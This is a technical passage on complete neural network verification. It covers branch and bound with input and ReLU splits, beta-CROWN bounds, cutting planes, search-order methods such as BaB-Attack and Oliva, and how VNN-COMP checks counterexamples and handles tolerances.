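The split at 0.7 divides the range of an input and separates the inputs that turn A on from those that turn it off. In a network with many inputs, these are different operations. An *input split* cuts the region into two smaller boxes. A *ReLU split* makes one chosen ReLU linear in each half, but the halves are generally not boxes.

The simplest input split halves the widest input range. On the safe instance, with the best slopes throughout, this rule splits at 0, 0.5 and 0.75. It computes seven bounds instead of the three needed when the first split is at 0.7, because it splits at points where h does not bend.

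Input splits still have practical advantages over ReLU splits. A smaller input box can narrow the ranges of ReLUs in every layer, while a ReLU split may not tighten the layers before the chosen ReLU. Both halves of a split box also contain inputs, whereas a series of ReLU splits can specify a combination of ReLU states that no input produces. But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each input once gives 32 cases for an aircraft network with five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image with 784 pixels.

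Bunel and colleagues compared ways of splitting on 188 properties of the aircraft networks. Their best method split inputs, each time choosing the one estimated to raise the bound the most. It solved 98.4 per cent of the properties with an hour for each, while Reluplex solved 79.3 per cent with two hours. Compared with halving the widest input, choosing inputs this way reduced the number of cases about tenfold, but splitting ReLUs made little difference.

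On MNIST networks with 784 inputs, the same input-splitting method solved only a few of the easy properties. BaBSR, the paper's method for splitting ReLUs, did best overall. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) also considers only ReLU splits, on the grounds that input splitting is inefficient when there are many inputs.

Input splitting is therefore the natural choice for a network with a handful of inputs, and ReLU splitting for an image classifier. But input splitting did worst on a set of small networks that Bunel and colleagues built with strongly correlated ReLUs in each layer, even though none had more than 25 inputs. One ReLU split in such a network can nearly determine the state of many other ReLUs.

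A search that splits ReLUs must also choose which one to split. ReLUs that are already fixed on or off never need splitting. BaBSR estimates how much each split would raise the bound, using quantities from a single backward pass. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's best few candidates, computes actual bounds for them and picks the best. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to decide which ReLU to split.

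### Making the bound respect the splits

A ReLU split adds a condition such as x − 0.7 ≥ 0, which the bound has to use. An LP solver can include the condition as another constraint, but CROWN and α-CROWN cannot. They treat the split ReLU as linear but still minimise the final linear bound over the whole original box.

The safe instance, with b = 0.7, shows how much this can matter. The table gives the minimum of h for each on/off pattern of A and B, first over the whole region and then over only the inputs that produce that pattern.

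| A | B | h in this pattern | Minimum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | Inputs with this pattern | Minimum over those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.7 + 0.3x | 0.4 | −1 to 0.7 | 0.4 |
| on | off | 4.9 − 5.7x | −0.8 | 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.055 |
| on | on | −5.3 + 6.3x | −11.6 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.055 |
| off | on | −9.5 + 12.3x | −21.8 | none | none |

A method that ignored the split conditions could fix both ReLUs and still have three negative bounds. With nothing left to split, it would leave a safe instance undecided. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete for this reason. To fix this, they use the fast bounds for most of the search and call an LP solver when the search stalls or a case has no unstable ReLUs left. They also proved that the search is complete if the LP solver detects every case that has no unstable ReLUs left and contains no inputs.

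*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for the LP solver by adding a term to the lower bound for each split ReLU. The term is −βt if the split requires t ≥ 0 and +βt if it requires t < 0, where β is any number that is at least 0. The bound stays valid because the term is never positive for inputs that satisfy the split. When β > 0, the term also raises the bound at inputs that the split excludes. Gradient ascent chooses the βs together with the slopes α.

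In the pattern with A on and B off, the condition on B is x − 0.85 < 0. The method adds β(x − 0.85) to 4.9 − 5.7x. With β = 5.7, the x terms cancel, leaving 4.9 − 4.845 = 0.055, the exact minimum for that pattern.

The impossible pattern, with A off and B on, needs both x < 0.7 and x ≥ 0.85. Here the bound becomes

−9.5 + 12.3x + β_A(x − 0.7) − β_B(x − 0.85).

Setting β_B = β_A + 12.3 cancels x and leaves a bound of 0.955 + 0.15β_A, which is already above 0 and grows without limit as β_A increases. A bound that can grow without limit means that the case contains no inputs, so the search can discard it.

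Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best α and β and fixed inner ranges, their bound equals that of the LP with split constraints. They also proved that branch and bound on ReLUs with this bound is sound and complete. They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties per network and an hour allowed for each property. The figures below are averages for the network they label Base.

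| Method | Time (seconds) | Cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with LP bounds | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN, splits chosen by BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, splits chosen by FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many cases as the LP method in a tenth of the time. Part of the gain comes from hardware, because β-CROWN bounds many cases at once on a graphics processor and LP solvers cannot easily do so. The difference between BaBSR and FSB within β-CROWN is a cleaner comparison, and it shows that better splits roughly halved the time.

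Another comparison suggests how much the split constraints contribute. On the network labelled Deep, with both methods choosing splits by BaBSR, β-CROWN averaged 205 cases and 6 seconds, while the method of Xu and colleagues averaged 2,455 cases and 106 seconds.

α,β-CROWN is named after these methods. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning version in the 2026 competition combines them with cutting planes, a branching method for activations other than ReLU, and mixed integer programming for smaller networks.

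### The mixed integer form

The same problem has a compact form in which the split of each ReLU is a variable. Let t be the input of an unstable ReLU, a its output, and δ a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Then a = ReLU(t) is equivalent to

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ t,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ t − l(1 − δ),  δ ∈ {0, 1}.

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force a to be 0, and the second then requires t ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force a to equal t, and the first then requires t ≥ 0. The full problem is to minimise h subject to these constraints for every ReLU, the network's linear steps and the limits on the input. This is a *mixed integer program* (MIP), because only some of the variables must be whole numbers. For the small network, the program minimises b + 0.3x − 6a_A + 12a_B over x, the two ReLU outputs and their two switches.

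The triangle relaxation follows from letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. As δ rises, the limit uδ rises and the limit t − l(1 − δ) falls. The output a can reach its largest value where the two limits are equal, at δ = (t − l)/(u − l). Putting this value into either limit gives a ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), so the upper bound is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u).

The candidate at x = 0.85 in the safe instance is spurious because the relaxation sets A's switch δ to 0.925 and its output to 0.2775, although the real output is 0.15. The extra 0.1275, multiplied by the weight −6, lowers the margin from 0.055 to −0.71. A real ReLU's switch cannot take a fractional value, and a ReLU split enforces this by fixing δ at 0 or 1.

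General MIP solvers also use branch and bound, so a ReLU verifier is in effect a MIP solver built for one kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues say that general solvers are slower here because they don't use the network's layered structure, cannot exploit inputs that fast attacks have already found, and run mostly on CPUs. But general solvers remain useful for small networks. In the experiments of Bunel and colleagues, a MIP solver did better than every specialised method on the networks with correlated ReLUs. Its ranges [l, u] came from the triangle relaxation, which gives narrower ranges than interval arithmetic and so makes the MIP's relaxation tighter.

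### Cutting planes and newer bounds

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it can allow combinations of outputs that the network cannot produce. A *cutting plane*, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any counterexample. MIP solvers have long used cuts. GCP-CROWN, which Huan Zhang and others published in 2022, brought general cuts into bound propagation, so a verifier can use them without an LP solver.

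BICCOS, published by Duo Zhou and others in 2024, derives its cuts from cases that the search has already discarded. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the formula. Suppose that the search has ruled out a case in which the ReLUs in a set R₊ are on and those in a set R₋ are off. With rᵢ as the switch of ReLU i, relaxed to lie between 0 and 1, the cut is

Σ over R₊ of rᵢ − Σ over R₋ of rᵢ ≤ |R₊| − 1,

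where |R₊| is the number of ReLUs in R₊. If every ReLU in R₊ is on and every one in R₋ is off, the left side equals |R₊| and breaks the inequality. Every other on/off pattern satisfies it. The cut applies throughout the search tree, including in cases where the search has not yet split those ReLUs.

In the small network, ruling out the pattern with A off and B on gives the cut r_B − r_A ≤ 0, which means that B can be on only if A is on. This is true of every input, since x ≥ 0.85 implies x ≥ 0.7. But a cut raises the bound only if it excludes the relaxation's minimum. Over the whole region, this cut doesn't, because the minimum has r_A = 0.925 and can have r_B = 0, which already satisfies the inequality.

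The search also discards a pattern that real inputs produce if h is positive for all of those inputs. For example, inputs with A off exist, but the search has shown that none of them is a counterexample. Discarding this case gives −r_A ≤ −1, so r_A must be 1.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints that the verifier has already computed to shrink the input box and narrow the ranges of the inner ReLUs. This creates no new cases, so it can work alongside any splitting rule. In the small network with b = 0.5, the linear bound is h(x) ≥ −0.4 − 0.6x, so h can be 0 or less only if x is at least −0.667. The search can discard everything to the left of that point without a split. Recomputing A's upper line on the smaller interval moves the left end to about −0.28.

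Some verifiers replace the linear relaxation with a semidefinite one, which also constrains products of the network's values. This can make the relaxation tighter but requires much more computation. Wang and colleagues report that one such verifier, SDP-FO, needed two to three hours per property on a graphics processor. Their method proved a larger share of test images robust on all seven networks in the comparison, because it could split many times in far less time.

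More recent results narrow this gap in computation. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) builds on SDP-CROWN, a faster bound derived from semidefinite programming. Its method keeps α,β-CROWN's search and replaces only the bound for each case. To save time, it optimises its additional multipliers once, for the whole region, and reuses them after every split. On the paper's benchmarks, the new bound without splitting did better than β-CROWN and BICCOS did with up to 150 seconds of branch and bound per instance. This is strong evidence for better bounds on those networks, but not yet for other kinds of instance.

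### Why the search must end

A ReLU split fixes one unstable ReLU, and that ReLU stays fixed in every later case on the same branch. With n unstable ReLUs, a branch therefore contains at most n splits, and the search tree has at most 2ⁿ final cases. In a final case every ReLU is fixed, so h is linear and all the conditions on x are linear inequalities. An LP, or β-CROWN with the best multipliers, can then settle the case exactly:

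- If no input meets the conditions, the search discards the case.
- If the minimum of h is above 0, the search also discards it.
- If the minimum is 0 or less, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

No final case needs another split. The search therefore ends either with a counterexample or with no open cases.

The argument requires every bound to be valid, and the bounds for final cases must take the split conditions into account, as the table of patterns showed. The input region must have linear limits, as a box does. The program also needs enough memory for the open cases, as well as the unlimited time and exact arithmetic that completeness always assumes.

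The limit of 2ⁿ final cases also requires the network to be piecewise linear. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers have successfully applied case splitting to other activation functions. But splitting a smooth activation function still leaves curved pieces, so the limit no longer applies.

Halving the inputs gives a slightly weaker guarantee, even for ReLU networks. As the boxes shrink, the bounds approach the true values of h, so the search is certain to finish unless the minimum is exactly 0. In the small network, the minimum is 0 when b = 0.645, and the only counterexample is then x = 0.85. Repeatedly halving the interval from −1 to 1 never produces 0.85 as a midpoint, and no valid lower bound for an interval containing 0.85 can be above 0. A program that tested only midpoints would therefore keep splitting for ever, whereas splitting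 on A and B leads to a final case whose minimum is exactly at x = 0.85.

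## Running the attack and the search together

On the unsafe version of the small network, one PGD run reached a counterexample in a single step, while branch and bound had to compute four bounds. Other PGD runs never found a counterexample. Verifiers usually run a short attack first because it is fast when it works. A failed attack proves nothing, so they then run branch and bound on the remaining instances.

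### Attack, cheap bounds, then branch and bound

The usual order has three stages.

1. Run an attack. If it finds an input x in the region with h(x) ≤ 0, answer "unsafe".
2. Compute a lower bound on h over the whole region, starting with the fastest method. If the bound is above 0, answer "safe".
3. Split the region and run branch and bound until it reaches an answer or the time limit.

SuperSimple, the plain tool in the 2026 competition, stops after the second stage, where it tries CROWN and then α-CROWN. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, goes further. Its developers say in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it tests a fixed number of sampled inputs, then computes increasingly tight approximations of the set of possible outputs, and computes that set exactly when it can.

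Suppose that the attack takes a seconds per instance and settles a share q of the instances, and that branch and bound would have needed s seconds on average for those. Attacking first then avoids an average of qs seconds of search per instance, so it saves time if a < qs. SuperSimple's attack settled about 30 per cent of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track. At that rate, a one-second attack saves time if the search would have taken more than about 3.3 seconds on average on the instances that the attack settles. Difficult searches take much longer, and one that fails uses the whole time limit, which was 116 seconds on the aircraft networks.

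On a safe instance, the attack adds only its own running time. The fast bounds add almost no further time, because branch and bound would start by bounding the whole region anyway.

Agate, a new entrant in 2026, ran its attack and its branch and bound in parallel. α,β-CROWN also attacks during the search. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it starts PGD from inputs that its bounding step produces, and each run gives an upper bound on the minimum of h. If a run reaches h ≤ 0, gradient descent has found a counterexample during branch and bound.

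When a complete verifier labels an instance unsafe, an attack may therefore have found the counterexample. Such a verifier combines several methods, often including PGD, so when it is compared with PGD alone, a high count of unsafe instances is weak evidence that splitting found the counterexamples.

The competition's run times suggest how often the early stages are enough. Six of the first 55 aircraft instances are unsafe. α,β-CROWN took 0.31 to 0.47 seconds on each of the six, while its proofs on neighbouring instances mostly took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent, took about 0.35 seconds on five of the six and 48.9 seconds on the other. Bright's proofs took at least 11 seconds. Most likely, a quick early step showed that the five were unsafe and the search showed that the sixth was, although the times alone cannot confirm this.

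### What plain PGD found in the 2026 competition

SuperSimple never splits a case, so all its "sat" answers come from PGD. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how many counterexamples a verifier could find without branching. On the main track, α,β-CROWN gave 1,182 "sat" and 1,982 "unsat" answers, while SuperSimple gave 1,007 "sat" and 544 "unsat". However, these totals cover different benchmarks. The organisers count 24 for α,β-CROWN and 17 for SuperSimple, but their detailed results list SuperSimple on only 16.

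The table compares the two tools on those 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | "Sat", α,β-CROWN | "Sat", SuperSimple | "Unsat", α,β-CROWN | "Unsat", SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 662 | 662 | 418 | 161 |
| CORA (image classification) | 127 | 126 | 25 | 21 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 50 | 34 | 50 | 31 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 47 | 38 | 139 | 54 |
| SoundnessBench (verifier test) | 45 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
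| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 38 | 35 | 139 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 33 | 33 | 127 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 29 | 29 | 121 | 120 |
| Eight others | 56 | 50 | 574 | 146 |
| Total | 1,087 | 1,007 | 1,607 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 93 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 34 per cent as many proofs. Without the safeNLP benchmark, which supplied 662 of the counterexamples, these figures fall to 81 and 32 per cent. On 8 of the 14 benchmarks where α,β-CROWN found any counterexamples, SuperSimple found just as many.

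Most of the difference in counterexamples comes from two artificial benchmarks. Of the 80 "sat" answers that separate the tools, 45 are on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from attacks such as PGD, and 16 are on SAT ReLU. The other 19 are spread across the remaining benchmarks, including nine on the aircraft networks. Each SAT ReLU instance encodes a logical formula with up to 100 variables. The inputs range from 0 to 1, but a counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1 in a combination that makes the formula true. Gradients probably give little guidance towards such isolated points.

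Branching may have contributed little even to those nine. SuperSimple missed three of the six unsafe aircraft instances discussed above, and α,β-CROWN solved each of them in less than half a second. It could have done so without any splitting, by using a stronger attack or checking the input derived from the first bound.

The difference in proofs is easier to interpret, because both tools compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. Without branching, SuperSimple proved all but one of the malware instances that α,β-CROWN proved, but none of the 266 that α,β-CROWN proved on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Branching is the obvious reason for most of the gap, though SuperSimple may also have run out of time computing bounds for large image networks without a graphics processor.

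SuperSimple's developer entered it in every benchmark, and the organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. Comparing only shared benchmarks may therefore exclude some of SuperSimple's worst results. However, its attack and time allocation were deliberately simple, so a better attack without branching would probably have found more counterexamples.

SuperSimple also had 14 answers that the organisers classed as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, all on SAT ReLU. α,β-CROWN had one, on SoundnessBench. The counts do not show whether SuperSimple's 14 were false proofs or rejected counterexamples.

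Other entrants' results also show that a tool can be good at finding counterexamples without being as good at proving safety. n2v, which includes a PGD attack, ranked fourth of the 13 tools by "sat" answers but tenth by "unsat" answers. NeuralSAT, which relies on a more elaborate search, returned slightly fewer "sat" answers than SuperSimple but three times as many "unsat" answers.

### Why verifiers search broadly

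When the attack fails on an unsafe instance, the order in which branch and bound explores cases can determine whether it finds a counterexample in time. Many verifiers split the case with the lowest bound first. This suits proofs, because a proof requires every bound to rise above 0. But splitting a case usually raises its bounds, so the search then moves to an older, less divided case with a lower bound, and the tree grows wide and shallow.

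A shallow case still contains many unstable ReLUs, so the candidate input from its relaxation is often spurious. A bound below 0 guarantees a real counterexample only in a final case, where every ReLU is fixed. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a search for counterexamples should reach deep cases quickly.

The order in which the search takes cases matters much less on a safe instance, because the search must discard every case. If the bounds and splits in a case depend only on that case, every order produces the same tree and computes the same number of bounds. Order can still matter when a method shares information between cases, such as cuts derived from discarded cases, because discarding one case early may help with later ones.

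### BaB-Attack and the instances that PGD leaves open

BaB-Attack (Zhang et al., 2022) uses the tools of branch and bound only to find counterexamples. It combines a top-down search that starts from the whole region with a search around *near misses*, inputs where h is small but still positive.

The downward part is a *beam search*, which keeps only a limited number of promising cases at each stage. It splits a case D levels deep at once, giving 2ᴰ smaller cases, and computes all their bounds together on a graphics processor. It then picks K of the cases with bounds below 0, choosing each with probability proportional to

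exp(−0.1·L),

where L is the lower bound. The next round splits those K cases by another D levels. A case with L = −20 is about 6.7 times as likely to be picked as one with L = −1, while the preference between −2 and −1 is only about 10 per cent.

Before the beam search reaches a final case, BaB-Attack passes the most promising cases to a MIP solver. Many ReLU switches are already fixed by then, so the solver works on a much smaller problem than the original.

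The method uses a pool of near misses to choose which other ReLUs to fix. PGD supplies the first near misses, and the verifier and the solver add more during the search. If nearly all of them have a particular ReLU on, *diving* fixes it on without exploring the case where it is off. *Local search* starts from one near miss, frees the ReLUs whose states differ across the pool, and keeps the others as they are. The solver then looks for the lowest h among the remaining inputs. Running PGD again from the near misses did not help, because earlier attacks had already optimised them.

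In the small network with b = 0.5, this can succeed where gradient steps fail. One PGD run alternated between 0.9 and 0.8, on either side of the notch. ReLU A is on at both points, while B is on at 0.9 and off at 0.8. If these points form the pool, diving fixes A on, and local search keeps A on and frees B. In both cases the solver searches from 0.7 to 1 and finds the counterexample at 0.85.

Diving can also exclude every counterexample from the search. If the pool contained only the near miss at −1, where both ReLUs are off, diving would fix A off and restrict the search to inputs up to 0.7, where h is never below 0.2. Finding no counterexample there would not help determine the label.

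Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on instances that had resisted strong attacks. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, followed by AutoAttack. They then gave the remaining images to α,β-CROWN and called an instance hard if the verifier could not prove it safe. They ran a general MIP solver and BaB-Attack for up to an hour each on every hard instance. The table covers six adversarially trained networks, with 10,000 test images for each dataset.

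| Network | Broken by earlier attacks | Proved safe | Hard | Broken by MIP solver | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |
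| Total | 13,430 | 29,965 | 3,200 | 56 | 88 |

BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, compared with 56 for the MIP solver. It was also faster, averaging 167 seconds per success on MNIST B, compared with 2,210 for the solver. Of the other attacks that search among inputs, the best was Square Attack with more steps than usual, which broke only seven instances.

The earlier attacks had already found 13,430 counterexamples, so BaB-Attack raised the total by less than 1 per cent. It also left 3,112 hard instances undecided. Many of these may be safe, or their counterexamples may be too hard for either method to find in an hour; the experiment doesn't show which. Two other networks, trained to make proofs easier, left only one hard instance between them.

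Zhang and colleagues also measured the contribution of each part on the two MNIST networks.

| Method | Broken on MNIST A | Broken on MNIST B |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided search with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided search with local search | 20 | 31 |
| All parts together | 20 | 32 |

On MNIST B, local search contributed far more than choosing cases by their bounds. The near misses from failed PGD attacks were therefore useful.

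BaB-Attack does not help with safe instances, because its beam search leaves most cases unexamined and diving excludes others without proof. A version that returned to every skipped case would be complete, but Zhang and colleagues expect it to need an infeasible amount of time and memory. They recommend first running attacks that need less computation, then using BaB-Attack on the few instances that remain.

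### Oliva: changing the order of a complete search

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, take a different approach, reordering the cases without skipping any permanently. Their tool, Oliva, can therefore still prove that an instance is safe. It gives each open case the score

λ·d/K + (1 − λ)·L/L_min,

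where d is the number of splits that led to the case, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, L is the lower bound on the case, and L_min is the lowest bound. The setting λ, normally 0.5, controls the balance between depth and the bound. A deeper case scores higher because its relaxation contains fewer approximations, so a bound that remains below 0 is more suspicious. A lower bound also raises the score, because the relaxation violates the property by more.

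The score is only a heuristic, since a very low bound may come from a loose relaxation. In the small network with b = 0.5, bounds that ignore the split conditions give −22.0 for the pattern with A off and B on. This is the lowest bound of the four patterns, so a search guided by these bounds would start there, even though no input produces that pattern. The patterns that contain counterexamples have bounds of −1.0 and −11.8.

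Oliva has two versions. The greedy version starts from the whole region and repeatedly moves to the half with the higher score until it reaches a case to split. The other version borrows from *simulated annealing*, an optimisation method that makes many random choices early and fewer later. It ignores the scores and chooses a half at random with probability

exp(−Δ/T),

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent each round. For Δ = 0.1, the probability is about 90 per cent at the start and 13 per cent after 300 rounds. This gives the search a chance to leave a branch that looked promising but contains no counterexample.

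The experiments covered 690 instances on five networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. The baseline used the same bounds and splitting rule as Oliva but took cases in the order they arose. The table shows how many instances, safe or unsafe, each method solved.

| Network | Instances | Baseline | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 87 |
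| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 | 63 |

Oliva is much faster than the baseline on CIFAR-10 but shows little consistent gain on MNIST. In the best individual results, it was 80 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 25 times faster on MNIST. The median speed-up over all networks was about 2.2 times, and on one instance the greedy version took about 50 times as long as the baseline.

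The benefit was mostly on unsafe instances, where the greedy version's median speed-up was about 2.5 on CIFAR-10 Base and about 3 on CIFAR-10 Deep. On safe instances, both versions took about as long as the baseline, as expected, since every method has to discard all the cases. This suggests that most of the additional instances Oliva solved on CIFAR-10 were unsafe.

The speed-ups were probably larger because the baseline takes cases in order of arrival, which explores the tree level by level and delays deep cases even more than taking the lowest bound first. In a test on CIFAR-10 Wide, Oliva's average speed-up was between 3.39 and 4.69 for values of λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the score depends only on depth, so exploring deeper cases first accounted for much of the improvement.

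The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative because all the tools ran on an eight-core processor, and α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues also selected instances on which the baseline had to split, without first removing those that a strong PGD attack could break. Their results show that a better order speeds up branch and bound on unsafe instances, but not how much it adds after a good attack. BaB-Attack's results measure that more directly, and the gain there was small.

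### Adaptive tree exploration

ABONN, a method that Kota Fukuda and others published in 2025, chooses cases by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which balances branches that look promising against branches it has explored less. It uses the same kind of score as Oliva, based on depth and the lower bound. It is again meant to speed up the search on unsafe instances, where a good choice can end it early. On a safe instance, it still has to discard every case.

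Zhang, Bandara and colleagues compared ABONN with the annealing version of Oliva on 34 unsafe instances. On many of those that took more than 300 seconds, ABONN found no counterexample, but repeated runs of Oliva did. ABONN still failed on one instance when they let it run past the 1,000-second limit. Repetition helps Oliva because each random run explores the tree differently, while ABONN follows a fixed policy. But several runs use more computing time than one, so the result does not show that Oliva's search order is better for the same total computing time.

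The 2026 competition provides a small test of these ideas in a working verifier, ACT from the University of New South Wales, which draws on ABONN, Oliva and other methods. ACT found more counterexamples than SuperSimple on SAT ReLU (50 compared with 34) and on the aircraft networks (46 compared with 38), but fewer on safeNLP (585 compared with 662) and CIFAR-100 (14 compared with 33). The tools differ in too many ways to attribute these results to search order alone. Still, the safeNLP and CIFAR-100 results show that a verifier with a sophisticated search can miss counterexamples that a plain PGD attack finds.

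## Checking a counterexample and settling a disagreement

Confirming an "unsafe" answer takes only one run of the network on the proposed input. The check can still go wrong, because two programs may read the same instance differently or compute slightly different outputs from the same input.

### The check in order

For a proposed counterexample x, the check has three steps.

1. Compare every value of x with the limits of the region. If any value lies outside them, reject x.
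2. Run the network on x with the software, number format and preprocessing that it will have in use.
3. Compute h(x) from that output. If h(x) ≤ 0, the instance is unsafe.

In the small network with b = 0.5, the input 0.85 lies between −1 and 1. ReLU A gives 0.15 and ReLU B gives 0, so h is 0.5 + 0.255 − 0.9 = −0.145, and the input is a counterexample.

The second step needs a fresh run of the network, because the output a solver reports may be wrong. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), solvers had to submit both the input and the network's output, but several gave no output or an incorrect one. The organisers discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them with ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks saved in the ONNX file format. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP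 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same practice, which continued in 2026.

Rounding alone can make an input fail the first step. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.1, ε is 0.2, and the specification gives the upper limit as 0.3. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.30000000000000004, so an attack that computes the limit itself can project a point just outside the region. To avoid this, the attack can read the limits from the specification and clip the input to them immediately before saving it at full precision.

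### Mismatches between programs

Many networks take rescaled inputs. For an image classifier, this may mean putting each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 1/255 on the 0 to 1 scale becomes 4/255 after the division. A program that applies 1/255 to the rescaled pixels searches a region only a quarter as wide as it should be in every direction. It can then label an unsafe instance safe even though its proof is correct, because the proof applies to a different instance.

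Rescaling can also reverse the meaning of the outputs. An example from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, uses scaled versions of the aircraft networks that select the output with the highest score instead of the lowest. Property 1, originally an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict", becomes a lower limit of −1,500. A checker that applied the original wording to the scaled network would test the wrong property.

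Clipping pixel values to the valid range can change the region being checked. With ε = 8/255, a pixel at 0.99 could rise to about 1.02, above the maximum valid value of 1. Some specifications allow such values, while others restrict the region to values between 0 and 1. If two programs differ on this, a proof for the larger region also covers the smaller one, and a counterexample from the smaller region also lies in the larger one. But a counterexample from the larger region may use pixel values that the smaller one excludes.

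Saving an image usually rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels, which can move a counterexample to a point where the property holds. If the network will only receive saved images, the check should restart from the first step with the rounded image.

A tie between two classes gives h = 0, which breaks the property under the definition used here. Many programs, however, resolve ties by returning the first listed class with the highest score, which may still be the true class. The specification therefore has to define whether a tie counts as a violation. With b = 0.645, the minimum of h is exactly 0, so the instance is unsafe if a counterexample needs h ≤ 0 and safe if it needs h < 0. Not every solver supports both forms. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate did not support strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

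Two programs that agree on the region and the property may still compute different outputs, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions and programs implement some network operations differently. The number format also matters. With b = 0.6450001, the minimum of h is 0.0000001, so the instance is safe, and double precision gives that value at x = 0.85. Single precision keeps only about seven digits of each constant and intermediate result, so it gives h(0.85) as about −0.00000012, a violation that the exact formula does not have.

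Such discrepancies affected the 2025 competition. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but caused no violation on another. The organisers decided to report two sets of results, one checked with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues note that two of the seven tools, NNV and nnenum, swap places in the ranking under the alternative scoring.

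Exact arithmetic can settle the sign of h at a given input. Every stored weight and input value is a fraction, and a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares, so a program can compute h(x) without rounding. This is slow for a large network, but the check needs only one run. The result applies to the network as defined by its stored weights. For the network's behaviour in use, the relevant result is the one from the software that will run it.

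### What a tolerance changes

A checker that requires h(x) ≤ 0 may reject a real counterexample because its software rounds the last digits differently. A *tolerance* avoids this by accepting inputs that miss a limit by a small amount. But it also changes the problem, so a safe instance can become unsafe.

When b = 0.64505 on the full region, the minimum of h is 0.00005, at x = 0.85, so the instance is safe. A checker with an output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts any input with h(x) ≤ 0.0001, so it would wrongly accept x = 0.85 as a counterexample. The same error occurs whenever 0.645 < b ≤ 0.6451.

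A tolerance on the input can have the same effect. Let b be 0.5 again, but let the region run only from −1 to 0.8245. The counterexamples start just beyond the right-hand end, at about 0.82456. The lowest value of h in the region is 0.00035, at x = 0.8245, so this instance is safe too. An input tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows x = 0.8246, where h is −0.00022. Recomputing the output would not expose the mistake, because the network does give a negative output at that point.

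The effect of an input tolerance is also harder to limit. An output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ moves the threshold for h by exactly 10⁻⁴, but an input tolerance of the same size can change h by 10⁻⁴ times the slope, or 0.00057 on the left wall of the notch. In a network with thousands of inputs, the changes from each input may add up to far more than the tolerance.

### The 2026 rule

Earlier editions of the competition allowed small violations of the specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, because one verifier might prove the original property while another returned an input that satisfied only the relaxed specification. With b = 0.64505, for example, both "unsat" and "sat" with x = 0.85 could have counted as correct.

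The 2026 rule treats inputs and outputs differently. The submitted input must satisfy the original limits with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, on a CPU, and check the output. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the output also meets the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points and overrules any "unsat" from another tool.
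- If the output meets the specification only within 10⁻⁴, the answer still earns full points, but it cannot overrule another tool's "unsat".
- Otherwise the organisers reject the counterexample.

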